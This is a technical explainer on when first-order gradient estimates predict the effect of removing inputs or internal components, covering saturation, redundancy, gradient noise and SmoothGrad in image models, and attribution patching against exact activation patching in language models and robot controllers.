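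Gradients from the steep part of the path also did better in a removal test. Miglani and colleagues ranked pixels by attribution, removed them from the top of the ranking and, separately, from the bottom, and measured the area between the two score curves. A larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 with the steep part alone, 0.25 with the whole path and 0.16 with the flat part alone. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) makes the same division, based on how the gradient maps look, and also favours the part of the path where the logit rises. The ordinary gradient comes from the last point of the flat part, so these results give reason to doubt the first-order estimate too.

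Plots of the score as the whole photograph is dimmed do not show how often the gradient estimate fails for a single region. Covering a dog's ear leaves the rest of the photograph at full brightness, and the score may saturate in one case but not the other. The region needs a separate plot in which only that region is dimmed. Averaging the slope along that plot corrects the gradient estimate, but there is little point in doing so for one region, because the removal test gives the same number in a single forward pass.

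The opposite error occurs just above a threshold. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use the score ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of zero. At x = 10.1, the first-order estimate is 10.1, but the removal effect is only 0.1. At x = 9.9, both are zero. In the path plot for x = 10.1, the slope stays at zero from the baseline until near the original input, where it jumps.

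### Redundant features and features that need each other

With two or more features, the outcome depends on whether one can substitute for another. The table compares three scores, all with a baseline of zero.

| Score | Input (x₁, x₂) | Removal effect: x₁, x₂, both | First-order estimate: x₁, x₂, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| x₁·x₂ | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
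| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

The two features in the top row are redundant because the score needs only one of them. The score for a film review containing "superb" and "wonderful" may behave this way, staying positive if either word is removed but not if both are. Shrikumar and colleagues use this case to argue that removal tests and gradients both fail to account for saturation. Zero is still the correct effect of removing one feature, as it was for the four neighbouring pixels whose sum was capped at 1.

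When two features are redundant, the path plot for removing either one is flat from end to end, as it would be for a feature that the network ignores. Only the plot for removing both shows that the network depends on them, and it looks like saturation. The gradient and the one-at-a-time test both give zero for each feature, so comparing the two maps would not alert the tester to the dependence.

Testing larger groups finds redundant features, but the number of groups grows quickly. Twenty regions form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of all sizes. A faster check is to replace all the regions and then restore each one on its own, which takes 21 runs for twenty regions. In the example, restoring either feature alone raises the score from 0 to 1. An almost blank image is very unlike the training data, so the results are best used to decide which groups to remove from the original image.

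In the product x₁·x₂, each feature is necessary, and the first-order estimate for removing both counts their joint value twice, as it did for the desk and the lamp. Along the joint path, the score is t² and its slope is 2t. The estimate uses the slope at the original input, which is 2, but the actual effect equals the average slope, which is 1. The error grows with the number of features. If the score is a product of ten features, each equal to 1, the estimate for removing all ten is 10, but the effect is still 1.

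A rising slope can also come from a threshold or from a curved response to a single feature. To distinguish these, remove the parts of the region separately and add up their effects. If the sum is larger than the joint effect, as with the product, the parts need each other. A sum smaller than the joint effect suggests redundancy. If the two are about equal, interactions are probably not the main cause, and the curvature lies in the response to the individual parts. (Interactions of opposite kinds can cancel, so this is a guide and not a proof.)

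The third score, the minimum of x₁ and x₂, comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. At (1, 3), a small change to x₂ leaves the score at 1, so the gradient for x₂ is zero, but setting x₂ to zero lowers the score to 0. The path plot for x₂ rises for the first third and then stays flat, which is saturation caused by another feature. Integrated gradients credit x₁ with the whole score, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Predicting the effect of removal is a firmer standard, and both methods fail it for x₂, because removing x₂ lowers the score by 1.

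### Gradient noise

A score can change smoothly over a large distance while its gradient fluctuates over a tiny one. For example, if S(x) = x + 0.01·sin(400x), the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, the removal effect is 0.99. This is almost the same as for S(x) = x, because the sine term never moves the score by more than 0.01. But the slope is 1 + 4·cos(400x), which swings between −3 and 5. It is −1.1 at x = 1 and 5.0 at x = 1.005, so the first-order estimate has the wrong sign at the first point and is five times too large at the second.

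On a path plot with ten steps, the score would look like a straight line, but the slopes would jump about. At t = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, they are −2.7, 4.6, −0.1 and −1.1. This jaggedness distinguishes noise from saturation and interactions, which usually give a more orderly slope curve.

A ReLU network can produce a similar pattern without a sine term. Whenever a unit switches on or off, the slope jumps while the score stays continuous. If the switching points are close together, the slope can jump up and down many times before the score changes noticeably.

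In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a photograph into a slightly noisy copy that a person couldn't tell from the original, and tracked an image classifier's partial derivatives for one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that such fluctuations cause the speckled look of gradient maps. They added that the speckles might instead accurately show what the network uses.

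A possible mechanism comes from *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017), which analysed untrained networks with random weights. In one experiment, the network's input was a single number, so the gradient could be plotted at 256 evenly spaced points. Neighbouring points had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units, but with 24 layers the gradients resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

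They also proved that the correlation between the gradients for two typical inputs halves with each layer, assuming that each input activates half of the units in every layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both. The two inputs therefore share only half of their active paths through each layer. After 24 layers, the correlation is 1/2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly slow this decline. With skip connections and batch normalisation (a rescaling of each unit's values), the correlation falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of layers.

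This evidence is limited as an explanation of noisy maps because it concerns untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect gradients to become less shattered during training. The assumption about shared units would also fail for two nearly identical photographs, which activate almost the same units. So the theorem does not establish that a trained network's gradient changes when the image changes too little to see.

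Later work on a trained network offers some support. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues ran the 16-layer network VGG-16 on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient for "barbell" changed much faster than the prediction, though this is a single example. They also note that the number of jumps in the gradient can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case.

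Measured counts of linear pieces are much lower than the worst case. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the number of pieces along a line from the origin through a training example was close to the number of units in the network before training. During training, it fell slightly and then recovered. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) reports a similar result for networks with three layers of 16 to 64 units. Large image networks have millions of units, so even one jump per unit could make the gradient very uneven, but it is uncertain whether the counts from small networks apply to them.

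In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) object that nobody had properly verified that fluctuating gradients or saturation make the maps noisy. They replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random noise and trained a convolutional network on these images. The corner carried no information about the label, yet the gradient there was not zero. They conclude that saliency maps are noisy because networks let irrelevant features through their ReLU units.

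The experiment shows that a large gradient does not prove that a pixel carries information about the label. But a network can react to an uninformative corner, and if it does, its gradient there is accurate. Overwriting the corner with different noise and measuring the score would show whether this network reacted to it. Kim and colleagues ran a removal test inside the network on 100 images. Blanking activations on the object reduced the lead of the correct class more than blanking those on the background. This supports their claim that background features matter less, but it does not rule out rapid fluctuations as a further source of noise. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still described it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

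Newer networks often use smooth units instead of ReLU. Most of the networks tested in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) do, including two vision transformers. Smooth units remove the jumps in the gradient, but the gradient can still change rapidly, as it does in the sine example, which is smooth everywhere.

### What averaging over noise repairs

SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

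smoothed gradient = (1/n) × sum of the gradients at x + ε₁, …, x + εₙ

Each ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the SmoothGrad paper, the maps looked best when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Fifty backward passes cover every pixel, so SmoothGrad is still much faster than sliding a square over thousands of positions.

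In the sine example, adding noise with σ = 0.01 brings the average slope to 1.00, close to the removal effect of 0.99. With 50 noisy copies, the random error in that average is still about 0.4, so a map can stop changing visibly before its individual values are precise. The slopes must also be averaged with their signs. Averaging their magnitudes instead gives about 2.6, because positive and negative swings no longer cancel.

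Sarpong and Commey explain that SmoothGrad, when it keeps the gradients' signs, estimates the gradient of the network's score averaged over noisy inputs, rather than the gradient of the score itself. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) describes it as the original gradient plus terms from higher derivatives. The two descriptions are compatible for a smooth score, because a local average of the gradient depends on how the gradient curves nearby.

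SmoothGrad averages gradients near the input, so it does not correct an error that arises further along the path. In the saturation example, the score is flat until x falls from 2 to 1. Noise with σ = 0.2 almost never moves x that far, so the average gradient stays at practically zero. With σ = 0.5, about 2% of the noisy copies fall below 1, and the estimated effect rises only to about 0.05, while the true effect is 1. SmoothGrad also does not fix the double counting in x₁·x₂, because independent noise with a mean of zero leaves both average derivatives at 1.

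Adding more noise does not always help either. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's maps to some pixel values being pushed outside the valid range. Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found that stronger smoothing makes maps more stable when the training data change but less faithful to the original gradient. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, warn that smoothing explanations through a surrogate model makes them less faithful, and that ReLU networks sometimes do rely on individual pixels.

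An explanation meant to predict the effect of removing inputs should be judged by how well it does so, not by how closely it matches the original gradient. If that gradient mostly reflects local fluctuations, moving away from it may improve the prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses a more relevant measure, infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in score that an explanation predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. It proves that smoothing can reduce infidelity under certain assumptions.

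There is little evidence that averaging gradients predicts the effect of removal better than a single gradient does. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they compared maps by eye, using 200 random images. In the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues, plain SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient and was sometimes worse, though that test measures information in the data more than the effect of removal on the original network. A practical check is to multiply both the single and the averaged gradient by the displacement for a dozen regions and see which result is closer to the measured effects.

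### Ruling out the replacement

The causes so far concern how the score responds to losing the region's content, but whatever replaces that content can also affect the score. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms partly because the evaluations they considered could not separate the effects of unnatural inputs from the faults of the model or the attribution method. Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021) report in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps* that networks tend to label heavily masked images as puzzle pieces, as the larger studies of greyed-out photographs also found.

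Repeating the occlusion with a second baseline helps to expose such an artefact. The removal effect can change with the baseline even when there is no artefact, but for a linear score the first-order estimate changes by the same amount. If the effect is much larger with a grey patch than with an inpainted background, and the estimates do not account for the difference, the grey patch is the most likely cause. The class whose score rises when the patch appears gives further evidence. A rise in "jigsaw puzzle" suggests that the network is reacting to the patch, while a rise in a similar breed of dog suggests that it lost useful evidence.

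Two causes often occur together, so the table gives the order of investigation and not a certain diagnosis.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The slope is constant, but the estimate and the effect differ | An error in the set-up | Check the score, baseline, region and signs |
| The slope is near zero at the original input and large nearer the baseline | Saturation | Repeat on the logit if the score was a probability; otherwise use the measured removal effect |
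| The slope is near zero except close to the original input | A threshold | Add more points near the original input |
| Single removals and gradients are all near zero, but removing the group has a large effect | Redundancy | Replace everything, restore one region at a time, then remove the likely partners together |
| The slope for a group rises steadily towards the original input | Features that need each other | Remove the parts separately and compare the sum with the joint effect |
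| The slope jumps about while the score changes smoothly | Gradient noise | Average signed gradients over noisy copies and compare the new estimate with the measured effect |
| A second baseline changes the effect, and the estimates do not account for it | An artefact of the replacement | Put the same patch on an unimportant area and see which class gains |

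## Estimating the ablation of internal components

A removal test can also overwrite a value inside the network, such as the output of one unit, instead of a patch of pixels. Researchers who study language models use the first-order estimate as a substitute for this kind of ablation because it takes less compute. Several have measured the estimate's error by computing both quantities for the same components, with the same score and baseline.

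### Pruning

The idea goes back to pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting the parts that contribute least. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, LeCun, Denker and Solla (1990) estimated how much the training loss (the average error on the training data) would rise if they set a weight to zero. They used second derivatives because training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero for every weight. If the loss is (w − 2)² and training has reached w = 2, the first-order estimate for deleting the weight is zero. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which matches the actual rise in the loss.

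Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2017) returned to first derivatives in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They multiplied a unit's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then averaged the absolute value of the product over many examples. This average does not vanish after training, because derivatives of opposite sign (for example, +3 on one example and −3 on another) cancel in a plain average but not in an average of magnitudes. They checked the criterion by correlating its ranking of units with the ranking from removing each unit and measuring the loss.

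In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind preprint, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) name this work among the origins of the estimate that researchers now use on language models. For these models, the score is usually a logit or a probability for a single prompt, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a minimum.

### Patching one activation

The language models in these studies are transformers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and neurons, which process each position separately. Both add their outputs to each token's residual stream, a list of numbers that later layers take as input.

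The blog post *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) explains the exact test and its approximation with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

Activation patching measures the effect of an activation exactly. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves all its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and overwrites one activation, such as the output of one head at the last word, with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute as usual, and the change in the score is the effect of that activation. Each activation requires a separate patched run.

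Attribution patching replaces these runs with the first-order estimate:

estimated effect = sum over the activation's numbers of (clean value − corrupted value) × partial derivative in the corrupted run

One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give every value this formula needs, for all activations at once. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each of them at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda puts the compute for the estimate at about four forward passes, which is 30,000 times less. Kramár and colleagues note that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

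The two prompts differ only in who gives the bag, so both methods find components that carry this difference. They miss components that detect whether the sentence needs a name at all, because these components behave the same way on both prompts.

Nanda restores one clean activation in a corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues put one corrupted activation into a clean run, which is a removal test in the usual sense, with the corrupted value as the baseline. The two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads have outputs x₁ and x₂, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

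| Score | Effect of removing one head | Effect of restoring one head |
|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 1 |

In all four cases, the first-order estimate is exact if the gradient comes from the run that the test alters and wrong if the gradient comes from the other run. Removal alters the clean run, and restoration alters the corrupted run.

Nanda also notes that the estimates for all the heads in one layer add up to the estimate for the whole layer. Estimates from different layers cannot be added this way, because changing an early head also changes the input of the later ones.

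### What zero, mean and another input mean for an activation

The choice of baseline is harder to check for neurons than for images. A grey square looks like something a photograph might contain, but nobody can judge by eye whether a neuron's value is normal. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024) lists studies that replaced activations with zeros, with their averages over the training data, or with noisy versions of themselves. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) also found little consensus on method.

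Suppose a neuron has the value 5.2 on the current prompt, 5.0 on average and 4.6 on the other prompt, and the score's derivative with respect to it is 2.

| Replacement | Displacement | First-order estimate | What the test removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.2 | 10.4 | The neuron's entire output |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.4 | Whatever sets this prompt apart from the average one |
| Value from the other prompt | 0.6 | 1.2 | The difference between the two prompts |

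Replacing the neuron's output with zero gives by far the largest estimate, but most of it comes from a constant output of about 5 that later layers receive on every prompt. Removing that constant may disrupt the network even if the neuron did nothing specific to this prompt. Replacing the output with its mean keeps the constant, but the mean can be a value the neuron never produces. For example, a neuron that always outputs either 1 or −1 may have a mean of 0.

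A value from another prompt is one the model actually computes, but its combination with the rest of the run may still be unusual. The definition that Kramár and colleagues use allows only values from other prompts, not zeros or means. The result also depends on the other prompt, so a small effect may only mean that the component does the same thing on both prompts.

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, components with a large measured effect but a small estimated one. These errors matter most when researchers use the estimates to choose which components to test exactly, because they never test the ones that look unimportant.

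Many of the false negatives involved the inputs to attention. A head computes a query at one position and compares it with a key at each position. The comparisons give attention logits, which a softmax turns into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of its logit, so the gradient estimate can fail as it did in the earlier sigmoid example, where it predicted a drop of 0.11 and the true drop was 0.86.

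The remedy is to recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and to use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In that example, this gives the correct drop of 0.86, and only the later steps are approximated linearly. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes. On one pair of prompts in the language model Pythia-12B, the plain estimate missed many important queries and keys, and this correction accounted for most of the improvement.

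### Cancelling effects

A component can affect the score directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

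Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem with a procedure called GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. They then add up the magnitudes of the resulting estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The sum is 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10. The match with the true effect is a coincidence, since a model with 32 layers would give 0.04. Either value is large enough to keep the component from seeming negligible. GradDrop discards the sign, so it can help find important components but cannot predict whether removing one would raise or lower the score.

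The evidence that cancellation causes these errors is mixed. Among neurons, the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected had direct effects 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two fit the explanation well. The third had no direct effect to cancel an indirect one, although two indirect effects may have cancelled each other.

### Softmax redistribution

Attention weights add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. Suppose a head attends to three words with logits of 3, 3 and 0, and copies the values 1, 1 and 0 from them. The weights are 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024, and the output is 0.976. If the first word is removed, almost all of its weight goes to the second, and the output is still 0.953. Removing both of the first two words reduces the output to 0, but removing either one alone lowers it by only 0.023. The gradient with respect to the first word's logit is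 also small, at 0.012.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a systematic bias in gradient-based methods. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2026) counters this bias by removing the part of the softmax gradient that represents the redistribution.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the gradient is used to estimate. In the example, it correctly indicates that removing one word has little effect and is misleading only about the effect of removing both. Leaving redistribution out of the gradient should therefore improve estimates for joint removals, but it can worsen them for single removals. Zhang and Wang's results partly fit this. When they compared estimates with exact patching of single heads, GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching on the most important heads in 12 of 13 tests. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, however, GIM lowered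 the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

AtP*, which combines the two corrections of Kramár and colleagues, lowered the same error to 2.9%. That result is weak evidence about the original method, because Zhang and Wang had to rebuild it from the paper. They describe GradDrop as suppressing the gradient of components whose activation region changes, whereas the original blocks the gradient through one layer at a time.

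### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang's preprint contains the broadest set of measurements. They compared attribution patching with exact patching on three tasks, in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the first task, the model must complete sentences like Nanda's with the right name. In the second, called Greater-Than, it must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the third, it must complete factual statements. To make the second prompt, they swapped the names in the name task and replaced the third token with a random one in the other two tasks. The score was the log-probability of the correct next token.

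The main measure is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of all the measured effects. Estimating zero for every component would normally give an error of at most 100%, and less if the five effects differ in size.

| Model | Task | Error of the estimate | Error with the gradient averaged along the path | True top five heads found | Kendall correlation |
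|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 18% | 3% | 88% | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | Greater-Than | 44% | 33% | 70% | 0.69 |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22% | 17% | 82% | 0.35 |
| Pythia-410M | Greater-Than | 36% | 25% | 74% | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M | Facts | 69% | 64% | 31% | Not reported |
| Gemma-2-2B | Names | 17% | 7% | 87% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 52% | 41% | 47% | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 20% | Not run | 78% | 0.41 |

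Across all 14 combinations of model and task, the error ranged from 7% to 69%. The lowest figure, for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, is doubtful because, according to a note under the paper's results table, the task is incompatible with Gemma, which splits a two-digit number into several tokens. The next lowest is 15%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the names task.

Larger models did not have clearly smaller errors. On facts, the error was 53% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61% for Gemma-2-9B. Zhang and Wang tested four models on both the factual task and at least one other task, and the factual task had the largest error in all four. The task itself may not be the only reason, because a random token is a more unusual replacement than another name.

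The fourth column is a check on the set-up. With enough steps, averaging the gradient as one head moves from its original value to its replacement gives the exact effect. With ten steps, the error for GPT-2 on names falls from 18% to 3%, as expected, but the error for Pythia-410M on facts falls only from 69% to 64%. Ten steps may be too few, although more steps did not help Pythia-410M on names, where the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. An error that does not shrink with more steps suggests that the estimate and the measurement differ in something besides curvature, such as numerical precision. Zhang and Wang don't explain this error, so the highest figures may overstate the error of the linear approximation itself.

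The correlations compare the two rankings of all the heads in a model. A Kendall correlation of 0.35 means the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs of heads, and 0.72 means 86%. Gemma-2-2B has the highest correlation on facts, but its estimates there for the top five heads are off by half the full range. The estimate can therefore rank the heads well and still poorly predict the effect of removing one.

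For some purposes, a ranking is enough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) uses the estimate to score the connections between components, then deletes the least important ones. It reports that this finds the part of a network responsible for a task better than the existing methods based on exact patching.

A good overall ranking can also misplace an important component. In GPT-2, L4H11, one of the heads that detect a repeated name, ranks 7th of 144 by measured effect on the name task but 27th by estimated effect. Its measured effect is 0.765 and its estimated effect is 0.174. Testing only the 20 heads with the largest estimates would have missed it.

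Errors like this are concentrated in a few components and recur across prompts. In another preprint, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a small illustration on GPT-2. Components with large errors on one set of prompts also had large errors on another, and the errors tended to have the same sign, so averaging over more prompts would not remove them. This regularity lets Zhang and colleagues correct the remaining estimates using a few exact measurements.

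### Which activations and baselines are hardest

Nanda reports that the approximation is decent for "small" activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for "big" ones, such as the residual stream. Zhang and Wang's median errors over all components and prompts are consistent with this.

| What the patch replaces | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4.1% | 5.1% |
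| Output of a neuron | 4.3% | Not reported |
| Input of a neuron | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 42.1% |

The typical head has an error of 4% or 5%, far below the errors for the top five heads. A median over all heads mostly reflects unimportant ones, so it is a poor guide to the error for the heads a researcher would want to remove.

The error also depends on the baseline. For GPT-2 on the names task, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 13.2% when they replaced activations with zeros and 4.9% when they used activations from another prompt. We would expect this if zero is further from the original value. But for Pythia-410M on the same task, zeros gave the smaller error, 9.4% against 13.3%.

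The output scale made less difference than in the sigmoid example. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 33% on the raw logit and 41% on both the probability and the log-probability, with overlapping confidence intervals. A single neuron probably changes the score too little for the softmax's nonlinearity to matter much. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, still recommend measuring the difference between two logits. They find that most patching effects are linear and additive on the logit scale, and warn that log-probabilities can saturate.

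### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network and not from the patched unit. To see what this means, take a neuron with input z and output f(z), and let S be the score as a function of that output. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the score with respect to z has two parts:

S′ × f″(z) + S″ × f′(z)²

The first part comes from the curvature of the neuron's own response, and the second from everything after the neuron, including later attention layers and neurons. Zhang and Wang compared the complete second derivative with f″(z) in three model families. The complete derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, and its correlation with f″(z) was only 0.04. Correcting the estimate with f″(z) alone raised the error above 750%. They infer that a correction needs second derivatives taken through the whole network, and they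 use these to score each estimate's reliability and improve the estimate.

The conclusion must be right for attention heads, because Zhang and Wang patch a head's output after its softmax, and that output enters the residual stream through a purely linear step. Any curvature must therefore arise later in the network.

Replacing a neuron's input has exactly the same effect on the network as replacing its output with the corresponding value. Yet in Pythia-410M, the gradient estimate of that effect is off by 35% when it starts from the input and by 4% when it starts from the output. The only step between the input and the output is the neuron's own response, so if the two samples of neurons are comparable, that response accounts for most of the error in the first estimate.

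The weak correlation with f″(z) does not contradict this, because f″(z) is only one factor in the first part of the formula. Suppose f(z) = z² and the score is 0.01 times the neuron's output, so that all the curvature is in the neuron. Then f″(z) is 2 but the complete second derivative is 0.02, so a correction that used f″(z) alone would be a hundred times too large. A fair test of the local explanation would multiply f″(z) by S′, which the backward pass already computes.

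### Two robot controllers

Attribution patching can also fail almost completely. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, a preprint from October, applied it to two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, which included replacing a word with a synonym, reversing directions (so that "left" became "right") and deleting the whole text. They then patched the output of the attention block in each layer of the part that generates movements and measured the change in the model's error against a recorded demonstration.

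| Model | Pearson correlation with exact patching | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

The correlation for π0.5 is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). That p-value implies only about 60 data points, so a weak correlation of up to roughly 0.3 is still possible, but not one close to GR00T N1.7's.

Reversed directions caused the most striking errors. In four layers of π0.5, the estimate was between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effect was between −0.05 and −0.35. The estimate had the wrong sign and was at least 38 times too small. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the Spearman correlation to 0.25 but left the Pearson correlation almost unchanged at 0.097, so they were not the only problem.

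The errors in the estimates are more likely to come from the network itself than from the squared-error score, and Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation in the layers concerned. The score's gradient almost vanishes near a perfect prediction, as the gradient of the training loss does in *Optimal Brain Damage*, and a first-order estimate is then too small. But this curvature can only make the true change more positive than the estimate, and the measured effects of reversed directions were far more negative. GR00T N1.7 also had the same kind of score and a correlation of 0.946.

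They also note that the estimate for π0.5 was worst in some of the earliest layers, where a change passes through the most later computation. π0.5 processes the instruction and the movement in shared attention layers, while GR00T N1.7 brings the instruction in through separate ones. Wulff and Cangelosi treat a link between architecture and the models' responses to language as a hypothesis, since the models also differ in other ways. Any architectural explanation of why the estimate worked for one model and not the other is also a hypothesis, since only two models were compared.

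## Deciding when to trust the first-order estimate

Wulff and Cangelosi would not have discovered that the estimate had failed on π0.5 if they hadn't also run the exact test. Someone who uses gradients to avoid exact tests needs another way to judge the estimate. Second derivatives give some warning of a bad estimate, but they take so much computation that a few exact removals are usually a better check.

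### The error bound

For a single feature, the error of the first-order estimate is at most half the largest curvature along the path times the squared displacement:

error ≤ ½ × (largest size of the second derivative between input and baseline) × displacement²

If the second derivative never exceeds M in size, the slope at a distance u from the input differs from its starting value by at most M·u. Adding up these maximum differences over the whole displacement d gives the bound on the estimate's error, ½·M·d². For a region, M is the largest curvature in the direction of the removal, and d² is the sum of the squared displacements.

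Zhang and colleagues give an exact formula for the error, in which curvature near the original input has the most weight. A change in slope affects the rest of the path to the baseline, so a change near the input affects more of the path than one near the baseline.

In the sigmoid example, the logit falls by 6 and the second derivative is at most 0.0962, so the error is at most ½ × 0.0962 × 36 = 1.73. The actual error is 0.757. The bound is useless here because a probability cannot change by more than 1, but it is more useful for showing how the error depends on the size of the removal. Halving the displacement halves the first-order estimate but divides the bound by four. The table shows the effect on the same sigmoid, starting from z = 4.

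| Decrease in z | Removal effect | First-order estimate | Error as a share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00185 | 0.00177 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.0294 | 0.0177 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.863 | 0.106 | 88% |

Enlarging a region can also increase the error faster than the estimate, even if each pixel changes by no more than before. The first-order estimate has one term per value, but the second-order term also includes every pair of values. A colour patch of 29 by 29 pixels has 2,523 values and about 3.2 million pairs. Many of the pairs' contributions may be zero or cancel out, but the gradient doesn't show whether they do.

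The bound requires a second derivative at every point of the path, but a ReLU network has no second derivative where a unit switches on or off. A cruder bound on the error, which does cover these networks, is the displacement times the largest difference between the slope at the input and the slope anywhere else on the path. For ReLU(x − 1) with x = 3 and a baseline of 0, this bound is 3 × 1 = 3, while the actual error is 1.

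Neither bound is easy to compute in advance. The largest curvature may lie anywhere on the path, so measuring it only at the input is not enough. Finding it means running the network at points along the path, including the altered input at the end. But a single forward pass at the altered input gives the exact removal effect, which makes the bound unnecessary.

Zhang and Wang tried to bound the error that remains after a second-order correction by estimating how fast the curvature changes. They measured the curvature at three points, including the fully patched activation. The bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. These results are reasonable support for their theory, but the bound can fail.

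### A reliability score

Zhang and Wang propose a warning sign that uses only the curvature at the starting point:

reliability score = size of the second-order term ÷ size of the first-order estimate

A score near 0 means the second-order term would barely change the estimate, while a score near 1 means the term is about as large as the estimate and could double it or cancel it. In the sigmoid example, the second-order term is 0.306 and the first-order estimate is 0.106, which gives a score of 2.9. The estimate is indeed unreliable here, since the true effect is eight times as large.

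Two backward passes are enough to compute the score, without the full matrix of second derivatives, which would have over 6 million entries for the colour patch. The first pass gives the gradient, and multiplying it by the displacement gives the slope along the path. The second pass, through the calculation of that slope, gives the rate at which the slope changes in the same direction.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error exceeded 50%. At a threshold of 0.3, the score caught 89% of the bad estimates and flagged 40% of all components. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad, so most flags were false alarms. These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad but only about 3% of the unflagged ones, so a low score was fairly reassuring.

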